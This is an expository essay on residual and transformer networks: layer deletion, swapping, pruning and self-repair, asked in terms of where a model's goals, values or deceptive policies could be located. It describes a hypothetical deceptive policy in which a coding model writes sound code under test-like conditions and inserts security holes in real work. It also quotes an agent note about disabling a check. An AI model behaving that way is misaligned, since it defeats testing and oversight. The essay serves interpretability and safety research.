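# Where goals and values could be located in a residual network whose layers are partly interchangeable

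## Residual networks and the question of where a goal could be

A residual network is a neural network in which each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. A layer is a stage of computation that takes a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by tables of adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and outputs a new vector. Training sets the weights. The vectors produced as the network runs on a particular input are its activations. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the design for classifying photographs, and almost every large language model now uses it or a close variant.

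Language models are used as assistants and as agents that carry out long tasks, so safety researchers want to know whether a model has learned goals or values in training and, if so, whether anyone can find them inside it. A developer who knew where a goal was could watch for it or try to remove it. But what it means for a goal to be somewhere in a network depends on how the network's parts combine, and in a residual network their outputs are added together.

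### Adding instead of replacing

Number the layers from 0 to $L-1$ and write $x_l$ for the vector that enters layer $l$. In a plain network each layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = f_l(x_l)$$

and nothing of $x_l$ survives except what $f_l$ lets through. In a residual network the update is

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

so the old vector goes forward intact and the layer supplies a correction to it.

Residual connections were introduced because, past a certain depth, adding layers to a plain network made it worse, even on its training data, which rules out overfitting as the cause. A deeper network could match a shallower one if its extra layers copied their input, but training did not produce that solution. Copying is easy in a residual network, since a layer only has to shrink its correction to zero. On ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, He and colleagues found that going from 18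 to 34 layers raised the plain network's error from 27.94% to 28.54% and lowered the residual network's from 27.88% to 25.03%. The two networks had the same number of weights at each depth.

A few months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, wrote out what the update implies over many layers. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} f_l(x_l)$$

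The final vector is the input plus each layer's correction. If we ignore its nonlinear functions, a plain network instead multiplies the input by one matrix per layer, giving $W_{L-1}\cdots W_1 W_0\,x_0$. Removing a term from a sum is milder than removing a factor from a product.

It is easy to read too much into the sum, though. Its terms depend on one another. With two layers,

$$x_2 = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1\big(x_0 + f_0(x_0)\big)$$

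and without layer 0 the result is $x_0 + f_1(x_0)$. The first correction has gone, and the second has changed as well, because its input has changed. How much it changes is a matter for experiment. The algebra leaves open the possibility that layer 1 makes almost the same correction as before, and also the possibility that it produces nonsense.

The design relies on the old vector passing through unchanged. When He and colleagues halved both the carried vector and the correction at every block of a 110-layer image network, its error rose from 6.61% to 12.35%. When they halved only the carried vector, the network failed to train properly. The network has 54 residual blocks, so halving the carried vector at each one shrinks what it carries from the first block's input to less than one part in $10^{16}$.

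### The transformer version

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector $x_0$ from a lookup table, and each token then has its own running sum. This running sum is the residual stream. A transformer layer updates it twice, once with an attention part and once with a feed-forward part, or MLP (for "multilayer perceptron"). In the form that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give for the models they studied, with the letters changed to match those above, the layer is

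$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(x_l)), \qquad \hat{x}_l = x_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{x}_l)), \qquad x_{l+1} = \hat{x}_l + m_l$$

Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the layer uses it. The usual version divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries, then multiplies by a learned scale. Norm is applied only to the layer's copy of the stream, so the stream itself is not rescaled. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) calls this arrangement pre-norm and reports that most large language models use it.

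Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes three vectors called a query, a key and a value (unrelated to values in the moral sense). It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. It then uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the current token's stream. Each attention part has several attention heads that do this in parallel. The MLP then works on each token separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit, and projects the result back down.

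After the last layer the network turns the stream into a prediction. It multiplies the normalised stream by an output matrix to get one score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts scores to probabilities:

$$z = \mathrm{Norm}(x_L)\,W_{\text{out}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. A correction that adds 1 to the middle score gives the top two tokens about 47% each. Because $x_L$ is a sum, one can split each score into a contribution from every layer if the final rescaling is held fixed. This split counts only direct contributions, and a layer can also affect the scores by changing what later layers add.

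*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own; layers read from it and write to it, and what one layer writes stays there unless another writes its negative. An MLP typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the units that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1. In theory, no single coordinate of the stream means anything, since one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, and get the same behaviour. In real models some coordinates do stand out, which researchers at Anthropic have provisionally attributed to Adam, a common training algorithm. Even so, the natural thing to look for in the stream is a direction, a unit vector that may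 combine many coordinates.

Some of the newest models change how the stream combines the outputs of layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the stream into several parallel copies and mixes them at every layer with learned weights. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Kimi announced in July 2026, has layers that retrieve selectively from earlier outputs instead of adding them all equally. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat both schemes and the ordinary stream as ways of storing and fetching information across depth. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most methods for studying a network's internals assume one stream. They trained a model with four streams, blanked two at a time, and restored one of the pair. With streams 0 and 1 blanked, restoring stream 0 undid 84% of the damage to the model's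 predictions on average, and restoring stream 1 undid 59%. Even streams that were alike by a standard measure of similarity could differ in how much damage restoring them undid. Findings about ordinary residual networks may therefore not carry over to these models.

### Values, goals and deceptive policies

It helps to say what one is looking for in terms of conduct first, and to leave open whether any model has it.

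A value is a standing tendency to favour some outcomes or kinds of conduct over others. A single refusal to help with a forged invoice does not amount to a value, but a model has one if it declines to help with many kinds of fraud, in different languages and under different pretexts, even when declining makes it less useful.

A goal is a represented outcome that a system's choices are organised to bring about. The behavioural evidence for a goal is that the choices change when the obstacles do. Suppose an agent has to get a program to pass its tests. One route fails, so it tries another, and it stops when the tests pass. An observer who knows which outcome the agent is pursuing can predict its steps better than one who knows only its habits. For the outcome to be represented, some state inside the system must also stand for it and help to select the steps. Behaviour can make it likely that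 such a state exists but cannot show what it is, and a large enough collection of habits might produce the same steps in every case anyone has tried.

A deceptive policy is a pattern of behaviour that looks compliant in some conditions and serves another end in others. A coding model might write sound software whenever the prompt resembles a test and insert a security hole when it resembles real work. Such a policy need not involve anything like a conscious intention to mislead. Because the behaviour differs between conditions, a tester who never tries the right condition sees nothing wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but cannot verify that it is absent. This limitation is a large part of the case for studying a network's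 internals.

### Four places to look

The simplest possibility is that a value or goal is in the weights of one layer. Some of the weights in layer 20, for example, would determine whether the model has that value or goal. An engineer could then change it by replacing only those weights.

The weights responsible could also be spread over many layers, each of which makes a small part of the correction. In that case, it might be impossible to locate the tendency in any one layer's weights, even though the weights as a whole fully determine it.

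A third candidate is a direction in the residual stream. Given a unit vector $v$, the number $v \cdot x_l$ measures how far the stream at layer $l$ points in that direction, and it might track or control how strongly the model is disposed to refuse a request. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing, but Barez and colleagues warn in their survey that this does not make it the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. A direction also stores nothing by itself. On every new input, some layers have to set $v \cdot x_l$ and others have to respond to it, so a claim about a direction does not specify which weights are involved.

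The last place a goal could be is partly outside the network. A language model produces one token at a time and takes its own earlier output as input, so an agent can write "first find the configuration file, then disable the check" in its notes and act on the note a thousand tokens later. The system usually also stores the keys and values that attention computed for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. This cache can outlast a single exchange. *DeepSeek-V4* describes keeping it on disk so that requests with the same opening text can reuse it. The text carried forward can strongly affect how an agent behaves. Kimi warns that the output of Kimi K3 may become highly unstable if the surrounding software fails to pass the model's earlier thinking back to it. The warning is about output quality and not directly about goals, but it shows that much of an agent's working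 state can be in its transcript.

These places differ in how long they last. Weights persist across conversations until someone trains or edits the model, while the network computes activations anew for each input. The cache is only a weak exception, since anyone with the text and the weights of an unmodified model can recompute it. So if a tendency appears in a new conversation and nothing in the prompt suggests it, it must come from the weights, whichever direction in the activations carries it. An aim that appears only late in a long task could depend much more on the transcript. A goal can also depend on all of these places at once. For example, weights in many layers might write to one direction whenever a certain sentence appears in the notes.

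### Tools for looking and for changing

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from activations, such as whether a statement in the prompt is true. A successful probe shows that the information is available at that point in the network, but not that the network uses it.

In steering, researchers add a vector $v$ to the stream while the model runs, replacing $x_l$ with $x_l + \alpha v$, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the vector is applied.

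Ablation removes a component or a direction from a network to see what changes. Researchers remove a component by setting its output to zero or to an average, and a direction $v$ by replacing $x_l$ with $x_l - (v \cdot x_l)\,v$.

A LoRA adapter makes a small change to the weights. It keeps a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two long, thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to $W$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 entries.

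### What would it mean for a value to sit in a layer?

The evidence suggests that layers in a residual network don't each have a unique job, which makes it harder to say where a goal could be. Csordás and colleagues, summarising earlier work, report that language models tolerate having a layer skipped, or two neighbouring layers swapped, anywhere except near the beginning and the end. In one case researchers removed half the layers with no significant loss on a broad multiple-choice exam, though performance in mathematics fell.

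The claim that a model's honesty sits in layer 40 of 80 could mean two things. The more obvious is that the model would lose its honesty without layer 40. This is false if the model is as honest as before with the layer removed and otherwise behaves much as before, and the same test might well rule out layers 39 and 41 too. The claim could also mean that layer 40 has to operate at a particular stage, after some layers have prepared its input and before others use its output. Moving the layer should then do harm, so if swapping it with a neighbour does little, that is evidence against this reading too.

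An exam score may be a poor stand-in for honesty, and a value might be more fragile than general knowledge, as mathematics seems to be. Only experiments on values themselves could settle this, but the objection doesn't explain what the original claim means. If the model is honest in a fresh conversation with nothing in the prompt to make it so, its weights are responsible, and nearly all of its weights are in layers that it may be able to do without individually.

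## Deleting layers and the view of a network as many paths

Researchers were deleting layers from trained image networks years before anyone tried it on a large language model. The best-known early experiment is by Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They explained their results by proposing that a residual network works more like many shallow networks that share parts than like one deep network. If that were literally true, it would be hard to find a goal in one layer, since many of the shallow networks might carry it.

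### Counting the paths

Take a network with three blocks, numbered from 0 as before. The last update is

$$x_3 = x_2 + f_2(x_2)$$

Replacing $x_2$ with $x_1 + f_1(x_1)$ gives

$$x_3 = x_1 + f_1(x_1) + f_2\big(x_1 + f_1(x_1)\big)$$

and replacing $x_1$ with $x_0 + f_0(x_0)$ gives

$$x_3 = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1\big(x_0 + f_0(x_0)\big) + f_2\Big(x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1\big(x_0 + f_0(x_0)\big)\Big)$$

The input $x_0$ now appears eight times, once alone, once in the $f_0$ term, twice in the $f_1$ term and four times in the $f_2$ term. Each appearance corresponds to a path from input to output. A path either goes through each block or skips it, so three blocks give $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ paths. A fourth block would double the number, because $x_4 = x_3 + f_3(x_3)$ contains $x_3$ twice. A network with $n$ blocks therefore has $2^n$ paths.

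Deleting $f_1$ leaves

$$x_3' = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_2\big(x_0 + f_0(x_0)\big)$$

in which $x_0$ appears four times. Half the paths have gone, and the same happens whichever block one deletes, since every path that enters a block has a twin that skips it and is otherwise identical. A plain network has the single path $f_2(f_1(f_0(x_0)))$, and deleting any layer breaks it.

These paths are routes through a diagram. They would be separate quantities that add up to the output only if every block were linear, and real blocks are not. For example, ReLU, a common function that turns negative numbers into zero, maps $3 + (-2)$ to 1. Applied to 3 and $-2$ separately, it gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3. So one generally can't compute each path's contribution on its own and then add the contributions to get the output.

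### The lesion study of 2016

Veit and colleagues trained a residual network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network has 54 residual blocks and 110 layers, since image researchers count each convolution as a layer. As a control, they trained a 15-layer VGG network, an older design with no skip connections, and gave all its layers the same width so that they could remove any of them. They did not train either network to cope with losing a layer.

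Deleting any one layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting one block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference. The exceptions were the few blocks that shrink the image and change the size of the representation, and deleting one of those lowered accuracy only modestly. A larger residual network trained on ImageNet gave similar results.

They then deleted several blocks at random, and the error rose smoothly with the number deleted. With 10 of the 54 blocks deleted, the error was around 20%, compared with about 6% for the intact network, though they describe this as a slight drop in performance. With 20 deleted, the damage was severe. Ten deletions leave $2^{44}$ of the original $2^{54}$ paths, or one in 1,024. (The paper mistakenly gives a factor of roughly $10^{-6}$.) Shuffling blocks also raised the error smoothly.

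Third, the researchers studied how the network learns. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the error would change with each weight. They sampled paths of each length in the trained network and measured how much gradient reached the input along them. The amount fell roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. But very short paths are rare, and more than 95% of all paths go through 19 to 35 blocks. The researchers multiplied the number of paths of each length by the gradient each one carries, and found that almost all the gradient came through paths of 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of the paths. They then retrained the network with a random 23 of its blocks active at each step, so that the paths being trained were mostly about that length. Its error was 5.96%, against 6.10% for the full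 network, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This suggested to them why deletion does so little. After $d$ deletions from $n$ blocks, the fraction of paths of length $k$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

so deletion mostly destroys long paths, and the short ones matter more. The formula supports this only up to a point. With 10 of 54 blocks gone, 34% of the paths of length 5 survive, but only about 8% of those of length 11 and 1.5% of those of length 17. Most of the paths that carry the gradient are gone, and the network still classifies about four images in five correctly. The number of surviving paths, even of the useful lengths, is evidently not a good guide to how well the network works.

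### Is it really an ensemble?

An ordinary ensemble is a set of models trained separately and combined, usually by averaging their outputs, so removing one model doesn't change the others. The 54-block network has about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ paths, but they share only 54 sets of block weights, and half of all the paths run through any given block. Deleting a block also changes the surviving paths, because the blocks after it receive different input.

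Veit and colleagues grant that residual networks are not strict ensembles and claim only that they behave like ensembles. Their main evidence is that performance changes smoothly as paths are removed. I think this evidence is weak, because any system in which each deletion does a little damage, and the damage roughly adds up, would show the same smooth change.

Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, asked how a layer can still work when an earlier layer is removed and its input changes. The ensemble reading leaves this open, because the number of paths is the same whether or not the later layers still work. If each layer built a new representation from the previous one, removing a layer would give the next one an unfamiliar input, and performance should fall close to chance, as it did for VGG. They answered that neighbouring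 layers refine one estimate instead of building new features.

The word "shallow" is also in dispute. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, worked out how much paths of each length matter in a simplified mathematical model of a residual network. For a network of depth $p$, the weight on paths of length $r$ is proportional to

$$\binom{p-1}{r-1}\beta^r$$

where $\beta$ grows with the scale of the network's weights. In a deep network nearly all the weight falls on paths close to length $p\beta/(1+\beta)$. With 100 layers, that is about 9 layers when $\beta$ is 0.1, 33 when it is 0.5 and 67 when it is 2. Under a common way of setting the initial weights, $\beta$ starts below 1 and the dominant paths are shorter than half the network. Training then raises the scale, largely through batch normalisation (a step that rescales each layer's activations), and the effective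 ensemble gets deeper.

Littwin and Wolf add that a residual network is not a real ensemble, because of the obvious dependencies within it, and that the ensemble picture alone does not explain why deep residual networks beat actual ensembles of standard networks. Their model also has weaknesses, such as treating the network's on-off units as independent coin flips. Veit and colleagues measured gradients in a real trained network, but a gradient shows how the error responds to small changes, not how the network produced its output. Neither result establishes how deep the important paths in a trained network are.

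### From image networks to language models

In an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues repeated Veit's deletion experiment on a language model, which to their knowledge nobody had done with a transformer before. They deleted each layer of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with 32 layers, one at a time. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other caused a nearly imperceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is, on average, about the next token of ordinary text.

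Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this more systematically, deleting each layer in turn in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models and also swapping neighbouring layers. They compared the next-token predictions with those of the intact models and found that the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy without retraining. Deleting middle layers did the least damage. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic in every model and left the predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Lad and colleagues think this layer is an extension of the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the rest of the network gets no input it can use.

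From these results and several other measurements they propose that a language model works in four stages.

- **Detokenization.** Early layers join neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention there falls mostly on nearby tokens, and some heads respond specifically to words that span several tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** The next layers work out what the words mean in context. A probe that has to tell whether "bank" has the same sense in two sentences does best around the middle of the network, where the model's own output matrix still reads no confident prediction.
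- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, MLP units that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, and the likely next token starts to emerge. These units are densest at about 85% of the way through.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, units that lower the scores of particular tokens take over and the prediction narrows.

Lad and colleagues call this a hypothesis, with approximate boundaries and stages that can overlap within a layer. Much of the evidence shows where certain units or information are found, not what each region is for. Still, if the stages are roughly right, layers are interchangeable only with nearby layers. A model might not need layer 15 in particular but still need something in the middle of the network to do that kind of work. A value could then depend on a region of the network without depending on any single layer in it.

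### Removing many layers at once

Engineers have a practical reason to delete layers, which is that a shorter model is cheaper to run. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, reasoned that deletion should be safe wherever the residual stream changes slowly, because the next layer then receives almost the input it expects. To find such places they measured the angle between the stream entering layer $l$ and the stream entering layer $l+n$:

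$$d(x_l, x_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_l \cdot x_{l+n}}{\|x_l\|\,\|x_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the run of $n$ layers with the smallest average distance, then "healed" the model by training small LoRA adapters on ordinary web text.

They tested the shortened models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Scores stayed nearly flat as they removed more layers, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after they had removed 45–55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. After healing, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily, even at the point where the exam scores dropped.

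Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last. This did great damage without healing, even when they removed few layers, but after healing the results were about as good as with the careful choice. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the network was cut and does not teach it anything new. If they are right, a poor score just after a deletion doesn't show that the deleted layers stored the ability the model lost, because the later layers may just be getting input they cannot use.

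*ShortGPT* (Men et al., 2024) reached a similar view of redundancy, and pruning researchers now commonly use a score called Block Influence, which marks a layer for removal if its output points in nearly the same direction as its input. Small changes to the residual stream can be important, however, and this score can miss them. A layer could leave the stream's overall direction almost unchanged and still write the small component that determines whether the model refuses a request.

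### Which abilities break first

Gromov and colleagues found that some abilities were more fragile than exam knowledge. When they pruned the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2, scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, began to fall as soon as they removed any layers. So did scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Scores on MMLU, a test of exam knowledge, stayed flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so errors building up over a long answer don't by themselves explain the drop.

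Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, deleted single layers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, programming and summarising news articles. The deletions mostly did little harm to summarisation, but removing certain layers sharply lowered mathematics and programming scores. Those layers differed between models and between tasks.

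Part of the damage was to very basic skills. The researchers gave a Llama model 200 problems such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token of its answer, so it could not fail by losing track of a chain of reasoning. Deleting layers near the middle still caused large drops in accuracy. Deleting layer 23 of the Qwen model caused many unbalanced parentheses in its code. Repetitive or rambling text, the cause proposed in earlier work, did not explain the failures. Qwen's and Llama's text stayed largely intact when the deleted layer was near those whose removal hurt performance most, and Mistral without its layer 24 gave perfectly good answers before it started rambling.

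Retraining helped less than one might hope. After removing a quarter of the layers from the Llama model, Shrestha and colleagues trained it on answers that the intact model had written. It regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks where it had to write out a solution. They also tried retraining all the remaining weights on GSM8K's own training problems:

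| Model | GSM8K, intact | Pruned | Pruned, then retrained (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral did worse, reaching 11.3% compared with the original model's 46.1%. So the mismatch at the cut cannot fully explain the loss in mathematics, at least with this amount of retraining. The deleted layers may have held something specific, or the shorter network may have too few steps left for the calculation. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), a successor to *ShortGPT*, studies models that reason at length and reports that pruning harms test-time scaling, the improvement a model gets from using more computation on its answer.

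Deleting one layer can be nearly imperceptible in Belrose's experiment and ruinous in this one. The experiments use different models, but they also use different measures. Perplexity averages over all kinds of text, and very little text is arithmetic. Suppose a deletion ruins the prediction of one token in a thousand, raising its loss from 0.1 to 5, and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by 0.0049 and perplexity by about half a percent. A deletion could also remove a value that matters only in rare situations, or a deceptive policy with a rare trigger, with as little effect on perplexity.

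### Redundancy and self-repair

Deleting a layer can do no visible harm for two different reasons. One is redundancy, which means the model had more support for its answer than it needed. Suppose three layers each add 2 to the score of the right token, which ends up 5 ahead of its only rival. If we delete one of the three and the other two still add 2 each, the lead falls to 3. The model still picks the right token, with a probability of 95% instead of 99%.

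Now suppose that a later layer reacts to the deletion by adding 1.4 more than it normally would. The lead falls only to 4.4. This is self-repair. If $D$ is what the deleted layer contributed directly and $R$ is what later parts of the network make up, the measured effect of the deletion is

$$T = D - R$$

or here $0.6 = 2 - 1.4$. Top-1 accuracy cannot tell the two cases apart, because the model picks the same token in both. One has to record what the later layers add with and without the deletion.

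McGrath and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another could compensate. Rushing and Nanda studied this self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) by ablating single attention heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a great deal from prompt to prompt, sometimes exceeding the head's original effect. No fixed correction can therefore turn the result of ablating a component into a measure of what it normally does.

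The final normalisation produces some self-repair even when no later layer reacts to the deletion. In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates, $(4, 3)$, the layer to be deleted supplies the 3, and the score is the sum of the coordinates after rescaling to length 1. The intact score is $0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4$, of which the layer contributes 0.6. Without the layer, the stream is $(4, 0)$, which rescales to $(1, 0)$ and gives a score of 1. The score falls by 0.4 instead of 0.6, so rescaling alone makes up a third of the loss.

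In *Is One Layer Enough?*, Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) looked for self-repair in six transformers that make predictions from tables of data instead of text. They skipped a layer, then decoded a prediction after each later layer, using a decoder trained for that depth. Damage from skipping an early layer generally persisted. When they skipped a middle or late layer, performance often dipped and then recovered within a few layers. They interpret this as self-repair, and it does show that later layers can supply what was lost. But those layers might have made the same contributions even with no layer skipped, in which case the recovery would reflect redundancy. Repair and redundancy can also occur together, if a later layer can do an earlier one's job but does so only when the earlier one has failed.

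Self-repair makes negative results hard to interpret when researchers are trying to locate a value. Suppose one layer normally writes most of the signal that leads a model to refuse to forge an invoice. If an auditor deletes that layer, a later one might write the signal instead, and the refusal rate would hardly change. The auditor could correctly conclude that deleting the layer doesn't stop the model from refusing, but not that the layer plays no part in refusals during normal use.

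## Reordering and replacing layers

Researchers who call two layers interchangeable may mean that the model still works when one is deleted, when the two swap places, or when a copy of one overwrites the other. A pair of layers can pass one of these tests and fail the others. This matters when looking for a goal or value because a swap keeps both layers' weights in the network, while deletion and overwriting each remove one layer's weights.

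### A two-layer example

Take a residual stream with only two coordinates and two layers that contain no nonlinear functions. One layer multiplies the stream by $I+A$ and the next by $I+B$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Layer A adds a tenth of the second coordinate to the first. Layer B adds a tenth of the first coordinate to the second, which is a different job. Running A and then B gives

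$$(I+B)(I+A)=I+A+B+BA$$

and running B first gives $I+A+B+AB$. The two results differ by

$$BA-AB=\begin{pmatrix}-0.01&0\\0&0.01\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting B leaves $I+A$, which is off by about 0.1. Overwriting B with a copy of A gives $(I+A)^2=I+2A$, which lacks B and applies A twice, and is also off by about 0.1. For the input $(1,1)$ the outputs are:

| Network | Output |
|---|---|
| Intact (A, then B) | (1.10, 1.11) |
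| Swapped (B, then A) | (1.11, 1.10) |
| B deleted | (1.10, 1.00) |
| B overwritten with A | (1.20, 1.00) |

With $\varepsilon$ in place of 0.1, a swap changes the result by $\varepsilon^2$ and a deletion by about $\varepsilon$. Any two layers will therefore tolerate a swap if their corrections are small enough, so tolerating a swap doesn't show that they do the same job. Two layers can also do the same job and both be needed. If both were copies of A, swapping or overwriting them would change nothing, but deleting one would halve the total correction.

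Real layers are not linear, but a similar formula holds. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics*, derive it for the attention part and the MLP of a single layer, and the mathematics is the same for any two smooth corrections $f$ and $g$. If a small number $\tau$ scales both, running $f$ first instead of $g$ changes the result by

$$\tau^2\big(Dg(x)\,f(x)-Df(x)\,g(x)\big)$$

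plus smaller terms, where $Dg(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which $g$ changes with its input. What matters is how strongly each correction responds to the other. Running both on the same input and adding the results leaves an error of $\tau^2 Dg(x)\,f(x)$, so a pair of layers might tolerate a swap better than running in parallel, or the other way round. Mudarisov and colleagues tested the parallel version by letting the attention part and the MLP of a layer read the same input. In GPT-2 Large they could do this in the 18 layers whose MLPs were least sensitive to the change, and the loss rose by only 0.02. Doing it in four of the most sensitive layers raised the loss by 0.29.

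Small corrections may not be the whole explanation in trained models. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) estimated the largest factor by which a layer's correction can magnify a small change in the layer's input. In the two-layer example this factor is 0.1. In GPT-2 Medium it averaged 17.7 for the first layer, between 1.06 and 1.47 for layers 4 to 11, and 0.75 for layer 20. In Pythia-410M it rose to 12.3 in the last layer. These are worst cases, and a neighbouring layer's correction need not point in the direction that is magnified most. Garcia also points out that the two terms in the formula can partly cancel. Still, when the factor is near 1, one can't assume that a swap will be harmless.

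### Running the middle layers out of order

Veit and colleagues swapped random pairs of blocks in an image network, except those that shrink the image, so some later blocks ran before earlier ones. The network's error rose smoothly as they swapped more pairs.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) compared a wide range of such changes in language models. They used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads a whole text at once instead of predicting the next token. They did not retrain Llama. BERT's standard tests include some fine-tuning, during which the model could adapt to the change, so they also tested BERT while training only an added output layer. The title compares each layer to a painter on an assembly line who adds a few strokes to a canvas or passes it on unchanged.

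Each experiment changed a progressively wider stretch of middle layers and left the outer layers alone. Llama's score was its median result on five benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is the intact model's performance.

- **Skipping** the middle layers lowered performance gradually.
- **Reversing** them did less harm than skipping them, so layers still contribute something useful when their input comes from the wrong neighbours.
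- **Random order**, averaged over ten shuffles, did less harm than reversal. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a shuffle keeps some layers in their trained order relative to one another, while reversal keeps none.
- **Running the layers in parallel** on the same input and averaging the results did less harm than skipping but more than reversal.
- **Copies of the centre layer** in place of all the others did by far the most harm, and performance soon fell to the level of guessing.

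Replacing a layer with a copy of another does more damage than skipping it. In the two-layer example, deleting B made only the second coordinate wrong, while overwriting it with A made both wrong. Something similar seems to happen in Llama. With five layers skipped, the remaining streams resembled one another about as much as they do in the intact model. With copies of the centre layer instead, they became less alike, and the last layers received input unlike any they had seen in training.

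Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a common way of representing information but perform different functions on it. The copying experiment supports this for the middle layers as a whole, but it is weaker evidence about any particular pair because it replaces many layers at once, always with copies of the same layer.

The parallel result is harder to interpret because averaging the outputs of $M$ layers, which gives $x+\frac{1}{M}\sum_i f_i(x)$, divides every correction by $M$ as well as removing the order. Performance improved a lot when the researchers fed the average back through the same group of layers three times, and the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to $M$. They attribute this to some layers acting only after others have prepared the input. But repeated passes also restore the size of the total correction, which would likewise take a number of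 passes proportional to $M$.

Skipping the same share of layers reduced performance in much the same way in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama2. Mistral-7B behaved like Llama2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

### Why mathematics suffers most

Llama's scores fell fastest on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on ARC, which contains science exam questions. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one problem about the cost of three sets of clothes, Llama with a few middle layers in parallel set up the right calculations but got the arithmetic wrong, giving 142 for 42 × 3. This fits Shrestha and colleagues' finding that deleting single middle layers damages elementary arithmetic. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports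 a milder effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where removing a layer lowered scores across more of the network on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, than on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

Sun and colleagues infer that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on layer order than tasks such as HellaSwag, because some step-by-step work happens within a single pass. This is plausible, since a network working out (7 + 5) − 6 may need one layer to write 12 into the stream before another can subtract 6. The later correction then depends strongly on the earlier one, and swapping layers does the most harm in such cases. But GSM8K scores also fell fastest when layers were missing, so part of the result may be that mathematics is fragile under any change, because one wrong digit spoils an answer that would be scored correct, whereas multiple-choice scores can stay high despite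 a good deal of noise.

### Training can make order matter less, or more

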